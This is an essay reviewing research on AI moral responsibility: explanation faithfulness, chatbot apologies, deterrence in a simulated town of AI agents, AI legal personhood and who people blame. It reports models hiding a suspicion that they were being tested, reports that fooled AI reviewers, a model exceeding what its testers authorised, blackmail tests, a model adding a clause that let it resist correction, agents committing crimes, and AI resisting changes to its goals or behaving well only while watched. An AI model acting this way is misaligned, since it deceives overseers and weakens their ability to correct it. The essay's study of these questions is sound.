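Many models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they reply, and most will explain a reply afterwards if a user asks. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what produced the answer. Without faithful explanations, nobody can tell from what a model writes whether a moral reason influenced its answer.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to compare what a model writes with what happens inside it. While a model processes text, its internal state is a long list of numbers. The researchers trained one copy of the model to describe such a list in ordinary language, and another to reconstruct the list from the description. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the description must have captured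 much of the information in the numbers.

When they used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The method does not guarantee that its descriptions are true, so they checked these findings in other ways. They present the findings as case studies, which do not show how often the model leaves such a belief unstated.

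Such an omission matters a great deal for moral criticism. In one of the blackmail tests, a model trained on the advice data wrote that using Kyle's affair would be "a fundamental betrayal of basic ethical principles". If it actually held back because it suspected a test, we could learn nothing from that statement about its regard for Kyle.

Written reasoning may also be becoming a worse guide. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models' reports on their own work can also mislead. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes write-ups that convinced AI reviewers that a model had accomplished something it had not, occasionally even when the reviewer had instructions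 to look for that kind of cheating.

In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 for training material that would make a model accept correction even in extreme cases. Claude slipped in an exception for changes that the model found abhorrent, which spoiled the experiment. When he pressed it to explain, Claude replied that it had added the clause itself, that its notes recorded no reason for it, and that it could only guess where the clause had come from. A sceptic about whether models respond to moral reasons could say that Claude was investigating its own behaviour as it would a stranger's. A believer could answer that Claude separated what it knew from what it was guessing, which many people fail to do when they explain themselves. There is also some evidence that models have a degree of self-knowledge, since a paper from October 2025 listed in Anthropic's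 *Transformer Circuits Thread* found that they can introspect on their internal states.

People are often wrong about their own reasons. An employer may sincerely believe that he turned down an applicant because she lacked experience, when her accent put him off. On Smith's view, he is answerable for turning her down even if he can't report his reasons accurately. Similarly, a model's unfaithful explanation would not show that it had failed to respond to a moral reason. Researchers would have to examine its behaviour or its internal states to find out whether it had responded, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues try to do.

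Unfaithful explanations are a more serious problem for a philosopher like McKenna, who compares responsibility to a conversation. If a model's explanations have no regular connection with its conduct, its critic is not really discussing that conduct with it. The employer's friends can argue with him about the applicant, and he may come to notice how he reacts to accents. The model would need a similar ability to correct its account of itself and to keep the correction.

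### Apologies and later conduct

Chatbots often apologise. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes a user who asked Google's Gemini for a story about a surgeon and got one about a "tall, lean man". When the user asked why it had assumed that the surgeon was a man, Gemini attributed the assumption to "a subconscious bias", apologised for perpetuating a stereotype and offered to try again. The next surgeon in that conversation may well have been a woman, but the apology did not change Gemini's weights, so another user who asked for the same story the next day was as likely as before to get a male surgeon.

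Magnus and colleagues compare such apologies with an ideal that the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology. Smith lists twelve features, including accepting responsibility, identifying the moral principle at stake and feeling appropriate emotions such as guilt. The person apologising must also commit to reform, and show that commitment by resisting temptations to reoffend for the rest of her life. Gemini's apology names the wrong and seems to accept responsibility, but Magnus and colleagues think Gemini feels no sorrow. They add that a chatbot uses "I" only because people do so throughout its training text, so it lacks the beliefs about itself that an apology expresses. They conclude that chatbot apologies are bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, roughly talk that has no connection to the truth.

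Semler would reject the part of this argument that concerns feeling, since she holds that a moral agent need not feel anything. The commitment to reform is easier to test, because it concerns what the chatbot does next. Magnus and colleagues rely on philosophical argument and a few exchanges from 2023 and 2024, and do not count how often chatbots repeat a mistake after apologising. A researcher could do so by having users complain about a mistake and checking whether the model repeats it later in the same conversation, after the subject has changed. The researcher could then repeat the check in new conversations, with and without giving the model notes on the old one.

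Magnus and colleagues allow that people could learn something from a chatbot's apologies, but only if it apologised more profusely for graver mistakes or refused to apologise when it had made none. One of their examples partly meets this standard. A user asked a chatbot based on the Llama model for links to its sources, and it gave dubious excuses about copyright and endorsement, with the same stock apology each time. When the user objected that the excuses made no sense, the chatbot withdrew them and said that it should not have made them. Those who think language models respond to moral reasons can count this as a small change in conduct in response to a good objection, but sceptics will suspect that the chatbot would have withdrawn the excuses under pressure even if they had been true.

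Many people apologise and then do the same thing again, and hardly anyone meets Smith's standard. But a friend who is always late and always sorry knows she has apologised before. Other people can hold her earlier apologies against her, and the embarrassment may eventually make her punctual. A chatbot without notes from earlier conversations has no record of the apologies it made in them.

Claude's conduct in the blackmail experiments changed lastingly because Kutasov and colleagues noticed a fault in one generation of models and trained it out of later ones, not because a model apologised. In a person, remorse can lead both to an apology and to better behaviour. A language model's apology changes its behaviour in later conversations only if someone keeps a record for it or its developers decide to train it again.

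## Deterring and retraining AI systems, and who answers for their harm

If criticism does not reach a language model, its developers and users can still deter bad behaviour, as the manager did with the camera when she could not persuade the thieves. They can also change the model by further training, which resembles the medication, or take away the tools it used to do harm, as she might have done by fitting a better lock.

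A penalty deters an agent only if the agent expects it and has a goal that the penalty would hinder. The agent penalized must also be the one that will face the next temptation. The watched thief meets these conditions because he wants to keep his job and will be the same man tomorrow. But a language model may run as thousands of copies at once, remember nothing of the last penalty and have no use for money.

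Retraining requires none of this. Developers talk of rewarding and penalising a model, but a low score in training would change the model in the same way even if the model knew nothing about it. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, cite a case in which Anthropic replayed an incident from 2026 where an AI model went beyond what its testers at the UK's AI Security Institute had authorised. The model involved began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, and newer Claude models did so in between 0 and 13 per cent. The newer models differ in other ways too, and may be better at noticing a test, so training against such behaviour may not explain the whole difference.

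### One agent and fifty-four sanctions

Hyland-Wood and colleagues also tested deterrence directly, in a simulated town of ten AI agents. All ten ran on the same version of Grok, which the researchers chose because Grok agents had been the most violent in an earlier simulation. Each agent had a written profile of its character and goals. On its turn each game hour, it could move, talk, vote or work. It could also punch, intimidate or steal from another agent, or set fire to a building, all of which the researchers counted as crimes. Punching or intimidating another agent earned 80 points of Influence, a score that raised an agent's pay. If another agent reported intimidation and the system confirmed the report, the offender lost 210 points.

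The sanctions had no visible effect on the agents that received them. In the experiment that let agents report crimes from anywhere in town, a sanctioned agent typically offended again on its next turn, after a median gap of one game hour. The agent committed another crime after 49 of the 57 sanctions, and seven of the other eight sanctions came just before a run ended. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

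One agent, called Anchor, committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. But its profile instructed it to "manufacture productive conflict", including through "physical confrontations". In its written reasoning, it treated a report as more of the conflict it was supposed to create, so there was no reason to expect a fine in play money to stop it.

The penalty was also too small. The researchers roughly calculated that agents reported only about a third of crimes. An act of intimidation earned 80 points, but its average penalty was about 69 points when every genuine report led to a sanction and about 34 when sanctions depended on witnesses. Even an agent that calculated perfectly would have kept offending. The experiment therefore shows only that a weak penalty did not deter an agent instructed to offend.

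The other nine agents may have responded to the threat. They committed 28 crimes when sanctions depended on witnesses, but only 11 when a signed record of every action made a genuine report certain to succeed. Their instructions described these rules, so the agents may have reacted to the description alone, though a sign warning of a camera deters people in the same way. Each set of rules was tested in only five runs, and the results varied a great deal. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also cite the simulation *Law in Silico*, in which language models committed fewer crimes when they expected harsher punishment, at least in single decisions.

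Prevention worked better. When the software blocked the four criminal acts, no crimes occurred in any run, though Anchor kept trying. Such a barrier works on any agent, whatever it wants or understands, but it stops only acts that someone has defined in advance. In one run that allowed a limited amount of intimidation, the agents reached the limit and turned to punching. Anchor could also still have insulted or misled the others. The researchers designed the blocking system, so they had an interest in this result, although they registered their plans beforehand and published their data.

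They did not try rewriting Anchor's profile, which would have been the simplest remedy. Anyone looking for a person to blame for the violence in the town would presumably start with whoever wrote the profile.

### Something to lose

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) expects penalties to work badly on AI agents in general. The law controls human employees and representatives partly through fear of fines, prison and a bad reputation, but AI agents do not by default value money or freedom. Developers could perhaps make them do so, but Kolt thinks this might backfire. An assistant that cared about its own money would have a reason to put its interests before its user's, and one that cared about its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down. Kolt adds that AI agents often do harm through incompetence rather than bad motives. For example, a fine would not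 correct a customer service agent that misstates a company's policy because it has never met the question before.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that courts could deter AI systems after all, because a system with goals will adjust to whatever helps or hinders those goals. It need not value money for its own sake, since almost any long-term goal takes resources, above all computing power. They therefore propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. If it harmed someone, a court could make it pay damages, and the systems running it would have less to spend on their goals. Those systems would thus have a reason to be careful even if they cared nothing for the law or the victim.

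Arbel and colleagues do not think it is enough to hold people liable for what their AI systems do. If a Walmart employee murders someone, the law punishes the employee and not only Walmart, because the employee knew about the plan and could most easily have prevented the murder. Similarly, developers and users cannot watch every decision an AI agent makes, and much of the point of using one is not having to.

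These scholars disagree with Kolt less than they seem to, because Kolt writes about what AI agents value and they write about what the agents need. Anchor's case is compatible with both views. Arbel and colleagues expect a penalty to work only if it sets back the agent's goal on balance, and losing Influence did not make it harder for Anchor to start a fight. Barring Anchor from acting for a whole game day might have worked better. But to choose such a penalty, a court would have to know the system's goal, and Arbel and colleagues themselves stress that nobody fully controls or observes how an AI system comes by its goals. They reply that resources are useful for nearly every goal, but this is less convincing for an agent that finishes its task and disappears before a court could fine it.

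A court must also punish the right system. Arbel and colleagues imagine Anna, who always gets the blame, and her identical twin, Betty. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. But if each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and only punishing both will work. Copies of a model could be like either pair of twins. A-corps do not yet exist, but Arbel and colleagues predict that the systems in charge of one would share control only with systems that have the same goals, because otherwise they might lose its money. They expect badly run A-corps to go broke and each survivor to behave like a single agent.

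Kolt's worry about backfiring also remains. Researchers have long feared that AI systems would seek resources because resources serve almost any goal, and Arbel and colleagues want to use this tendency to control them. A system with something to lose has a reason to behave well, but also more reason to hide what it does. Even retraining can have this effect. Arbel and colleagues note that an AI system may resist changes to its goals because new goals would keep it from achieving its current ones. Such a system might behave well only while it thought its developers were watching.

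Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, reach a similar proposal with a different argument. They treat being a person as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, where doing so solves a problem. Their main example is an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. Maritime law faced a similar problem with ships whose owners were abroad or impossible to identify. A court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the people it harmed, even though nobody thinks the ship is conscious. A court could similarly seize an AI system's funds or stop its software from running.

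Leibo and colleagues recognise that such a system might escape by copying itself under a new name, much as some business owners close a company and open another to avoid its debts. They suggest registering AI agents under non-transferable identities and having the companies that supply the underlying models refuse to serve sanctioned agents. They also borrow an idea from Roman law, under which a slave could do business with a separate fund, the *peculium*, and the owner was liable only up to its value. An AI agent might similarly need a deposit or insurance before it could trade.

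However, arresting a ship gives the victims something to sell and gives the owner a reason to come to court. It does not deter the ship itself. If an AI system has no owner, seizing its money can still compensate the victims, but this would be worth doing even if the system could not be deterred. The comparison with ships is therefore a better argument for compensation than for deterrence.

Neither proposal implies that AI systems deserve blame. Responding to incentives is a very low standard. Even bacteria meet it, since they swim towards nutrients and away from toxins, as Arbel and colleagues mention. An A-corp that took more care after paying damages would be responding to incentives, like the thief watched by a camera, and only a theory like Schlick's would call it responsible for that reason.

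### Responsibility gaps

Victims may still want to know who is responsible if the system is not. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody may be responsible when the machine is one that learns. With an ordinary car, the driver is responsible for how it moves when it works properly, and the manufacturer is responsible if the brakes fail because it fitted them badly. But a learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it has encountered since it left the factory. Its makers cannot predict what it will do, and its users cannot fully control it, so it seems unfair to hold either responsible. Matthias called this a responsibility gap. His reasoning is close to Wallace's view that people should face sanctions only for what they had the power to avoid.

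In his 2007 article "Killer Robots", Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It would be unfair to blame its programmers if they had warned the army that it could make such choices, or to blame the officer who sent it, who did not order the bombing. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense either, because it cannot suffer. Since no one could fairly be held responsible, Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, rather than use them and blame the machine.

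In 2016, John Danaher described a different gap, which he called a retribution gap. People who suffer harm often look for a culprit who deserves to be punished, but if an AI system caused the harm, there may be none. Danaher feared that people would then find scapegoats. Critics have replied that people can learn to control their wish for retribution, and that a conflict between this wish and the law is dangerous only if it destabilises the law. Pereboom would go further and say that nothing is missing when there is nobody to punish, because he thinks nobody deserves to suffer for a wrong.

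A common reply to Matthias is that makers and users remain answerable because they chose to make and use the machine. Deborah Johnson holds that responsibility gaps will arise only if designers let them. Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that people are responsible precisely because they deploy a system they neither understand nor control. Brink similarly denies that incompetence excuses people who are responsible for being incompetent. A company that knowingly releases a system whose behaviour it cannot foresee can hardly use that lack of foresight as an excuse for what the system does.

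The reply has limits. A company that releases a system recklessly is to blame for being reckless, which is not as bad as doing on purpose what the system did. A company that took every reasonable precaution may not be to blame at all. But many accidents that involve no AI are also no one's fault, and the law can still make someone pay for them.

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had told a passenger whose grandmother had died that he could claim a reduced fare for bereaved travellers after buying his ticket. He could not, and the airline refused to pay. The tribunal ordered it to compensate him. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, describe the ruling as holding Air Canada as responsible for what its chatbot told customers as for the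 rest of its website. They treat the airline's defence as an attempt at "agency laundering", in which a company uses an algorithm to distance itself from something it is responsible for.

The tribunal did not have to decide whether the chatbot could understand a complaint, because the airline was answerable either way. Kolt's point about competence also applies, since a penalty could not have made the chatbot better informed, but it gave the airline a reason to check what its chatbot told people. The case was easy, though, because a single known company was behind the chatbot and could afford to pay. The ruling is less helpful for systems that have no identifiable owner or that many companies and volunteers have built together.

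### Whom people blame and want to punish

Danaher's gap exists only if people want to punish AI systems. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020) asked 3,559 people about this in two studies, using stories about harm in medicine and war. Participants in the main study rated how much punishment each agent deserved on a scale from 0 to 3, giving AI systems and robots an average of 1.42 and humans 2.41. They wanted to punish the machines even though they thought the machines were barely aware of what they were doing (0.54, compared with 1.92 for humans).

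On average, the participants denied that this punishment would deter the machine or satisfy the need for retribution, and they opposed letting machines own assets, without which a machine could not pay a fine. They did think that a machine could learn from its wrongdoing, but those who thought so wanted no more punishment than those who did not. Those who believed in deterrence or retribution wanted somewhat more. So the wish to punish machines does not seem to be a wish to retrain them. Ungless and colleagues fear a "satisfaction gap", in which victims remain dissatisfied whatever a court does to the company or the machine, and they call for more research on which responses would satisfy victims.

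In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) compared how much people blame three kinds of agent. They gave 513 Americans a story in which "Jarvis" uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or did not. With the effects of other factors set aside, knowledge had a large effect on blame (about 22 per cent of the variation) and the kind of agent had a small one (about 4 per cent). Participants were as willing to say that the robot knew about the pollution as that the employee did, even when they could have said that it merely "had information".

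The robot did receive less blame than the employee or the company when the pollution made many people ill. This happened in versions of the story where a dry season made the pollution severe. In other versions, rain diluted it and nobody was hurt. People usually blame human beings more for worse outcomes, but participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody was hurt. Stuart and Kneer suspect that serious harm makes people look for a human being who is really responsible. The difference between the robot's two outcomes only just reached statistical significance, so the finding needs repeating. If it is real, developers should be careful about training a robot on people's complaints, because the robot might receive the mildest criticism when it did the most harm.

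In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) tested several senses of responsibility separately in two experiments, each with 200 people, about decisions to release defendants on bail. Participants blamed AI systems and humans about equally for the same decision, and expected both to justify it. But they were less inclined to say that protecting the defendant's rights was the AI system's task or obligation. Blaming a system for failing at a job they had not fully entrusted to it looks inconsistent, unless they were using "blame" loosely to mean that the system had caused something bad.

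### Blame that shields the maker

If people blame the machine, they may blame the people who made it less. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and her co-authors raised a legal version of this worry in 2017, arguing that making AI systems legal persons would create "liability shields" for humans. Altehenger and Menges, who defend blaming AI systems, replied that this danger is one consideration among others.

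Their answer is reasonable as long as blame is an attitude, because nobody has a fixed amount of it. A customer who objects to a robot waiter that serves white people first can be just as angry with the company that built it, and will probably be angrier. Some evidence suggests that people do blame both. In the study of punishment by Lima and colleagues, participants also held people and companies connected with the machine responsible, including its manufacturer, and wanted to punish them. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants rated who caused a harm and who was to blame. Adding a developer to the story lowered their ratings of the human user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI system, so the developer's share of responsibility did not seem to come from the AI system.

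An earlier experiment cited in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also supports the worry. It used stories based on real AI failures. When a story described a moral violation, participants thought the AI system had acted more wrongly, but did not think worse of the organisation, programmers or users behind it.

An American jury may have to divide the fault for an injury into percentages that add up to 100, and the victim's compensation depends on those percentages. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in stories about harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping carried out with a cloned voice. Each juror judged two of four stories and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system itself. As many as 36 per cent gave some of the fault to the AI system. The researchers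 then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again without it.

Unlike Air Canada, the company often did not inherit all of the system's share. Where a juror had blamed the AI system, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user in between 27 and 73 per cent of cases, depending on how the researchers calculated it. For example, a juror might first give the company 50 per cent, the AI system 30 per cent, and the user and the victim 10 per cent each. If the juror then divides the system's share equally among the other three, the victim's share rises to 20 per cent. On a loss of $100,000, the victim would receive $80,000, instead of $90,000 if the company had inherited the whole share. The researchers' method of calculation matters because even a juror who kept the other shares in proportion would raise the victim's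 to about 14 per cent.

This complicates the worry that blaming machines protects their makers. When jurors could no longer blame the AI system, some of the blame they had given it went to parties other than the company, so removing the system from the list did not make them hold the company fully answerable for it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making companies and users who are careless with generative AI jointly liable, so that the victim could collect everything she is owed from either of them. In the example, she could get the whole $80,000 from the company even if the user had no money. She would still lose the $20,000 that reflects her own share, so a court would also have to tell jurors that the company answers for what its system did.

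The proposals to give AI systems their own assets carry a similar risk. A Roman owner's liability was limited to the slave's fund. If a company's liability were limited to its AI system's deposit, the company could keep the profits from a dangerous system and leave the victims to share whatever the deposit contained. Arbel and colleagues would also let courts hold an A-corp's human owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. A legislature that adopted either scheme would have to let victims make such claims against the system's owners, or require a deposit large enough to cover the harm the system might do.
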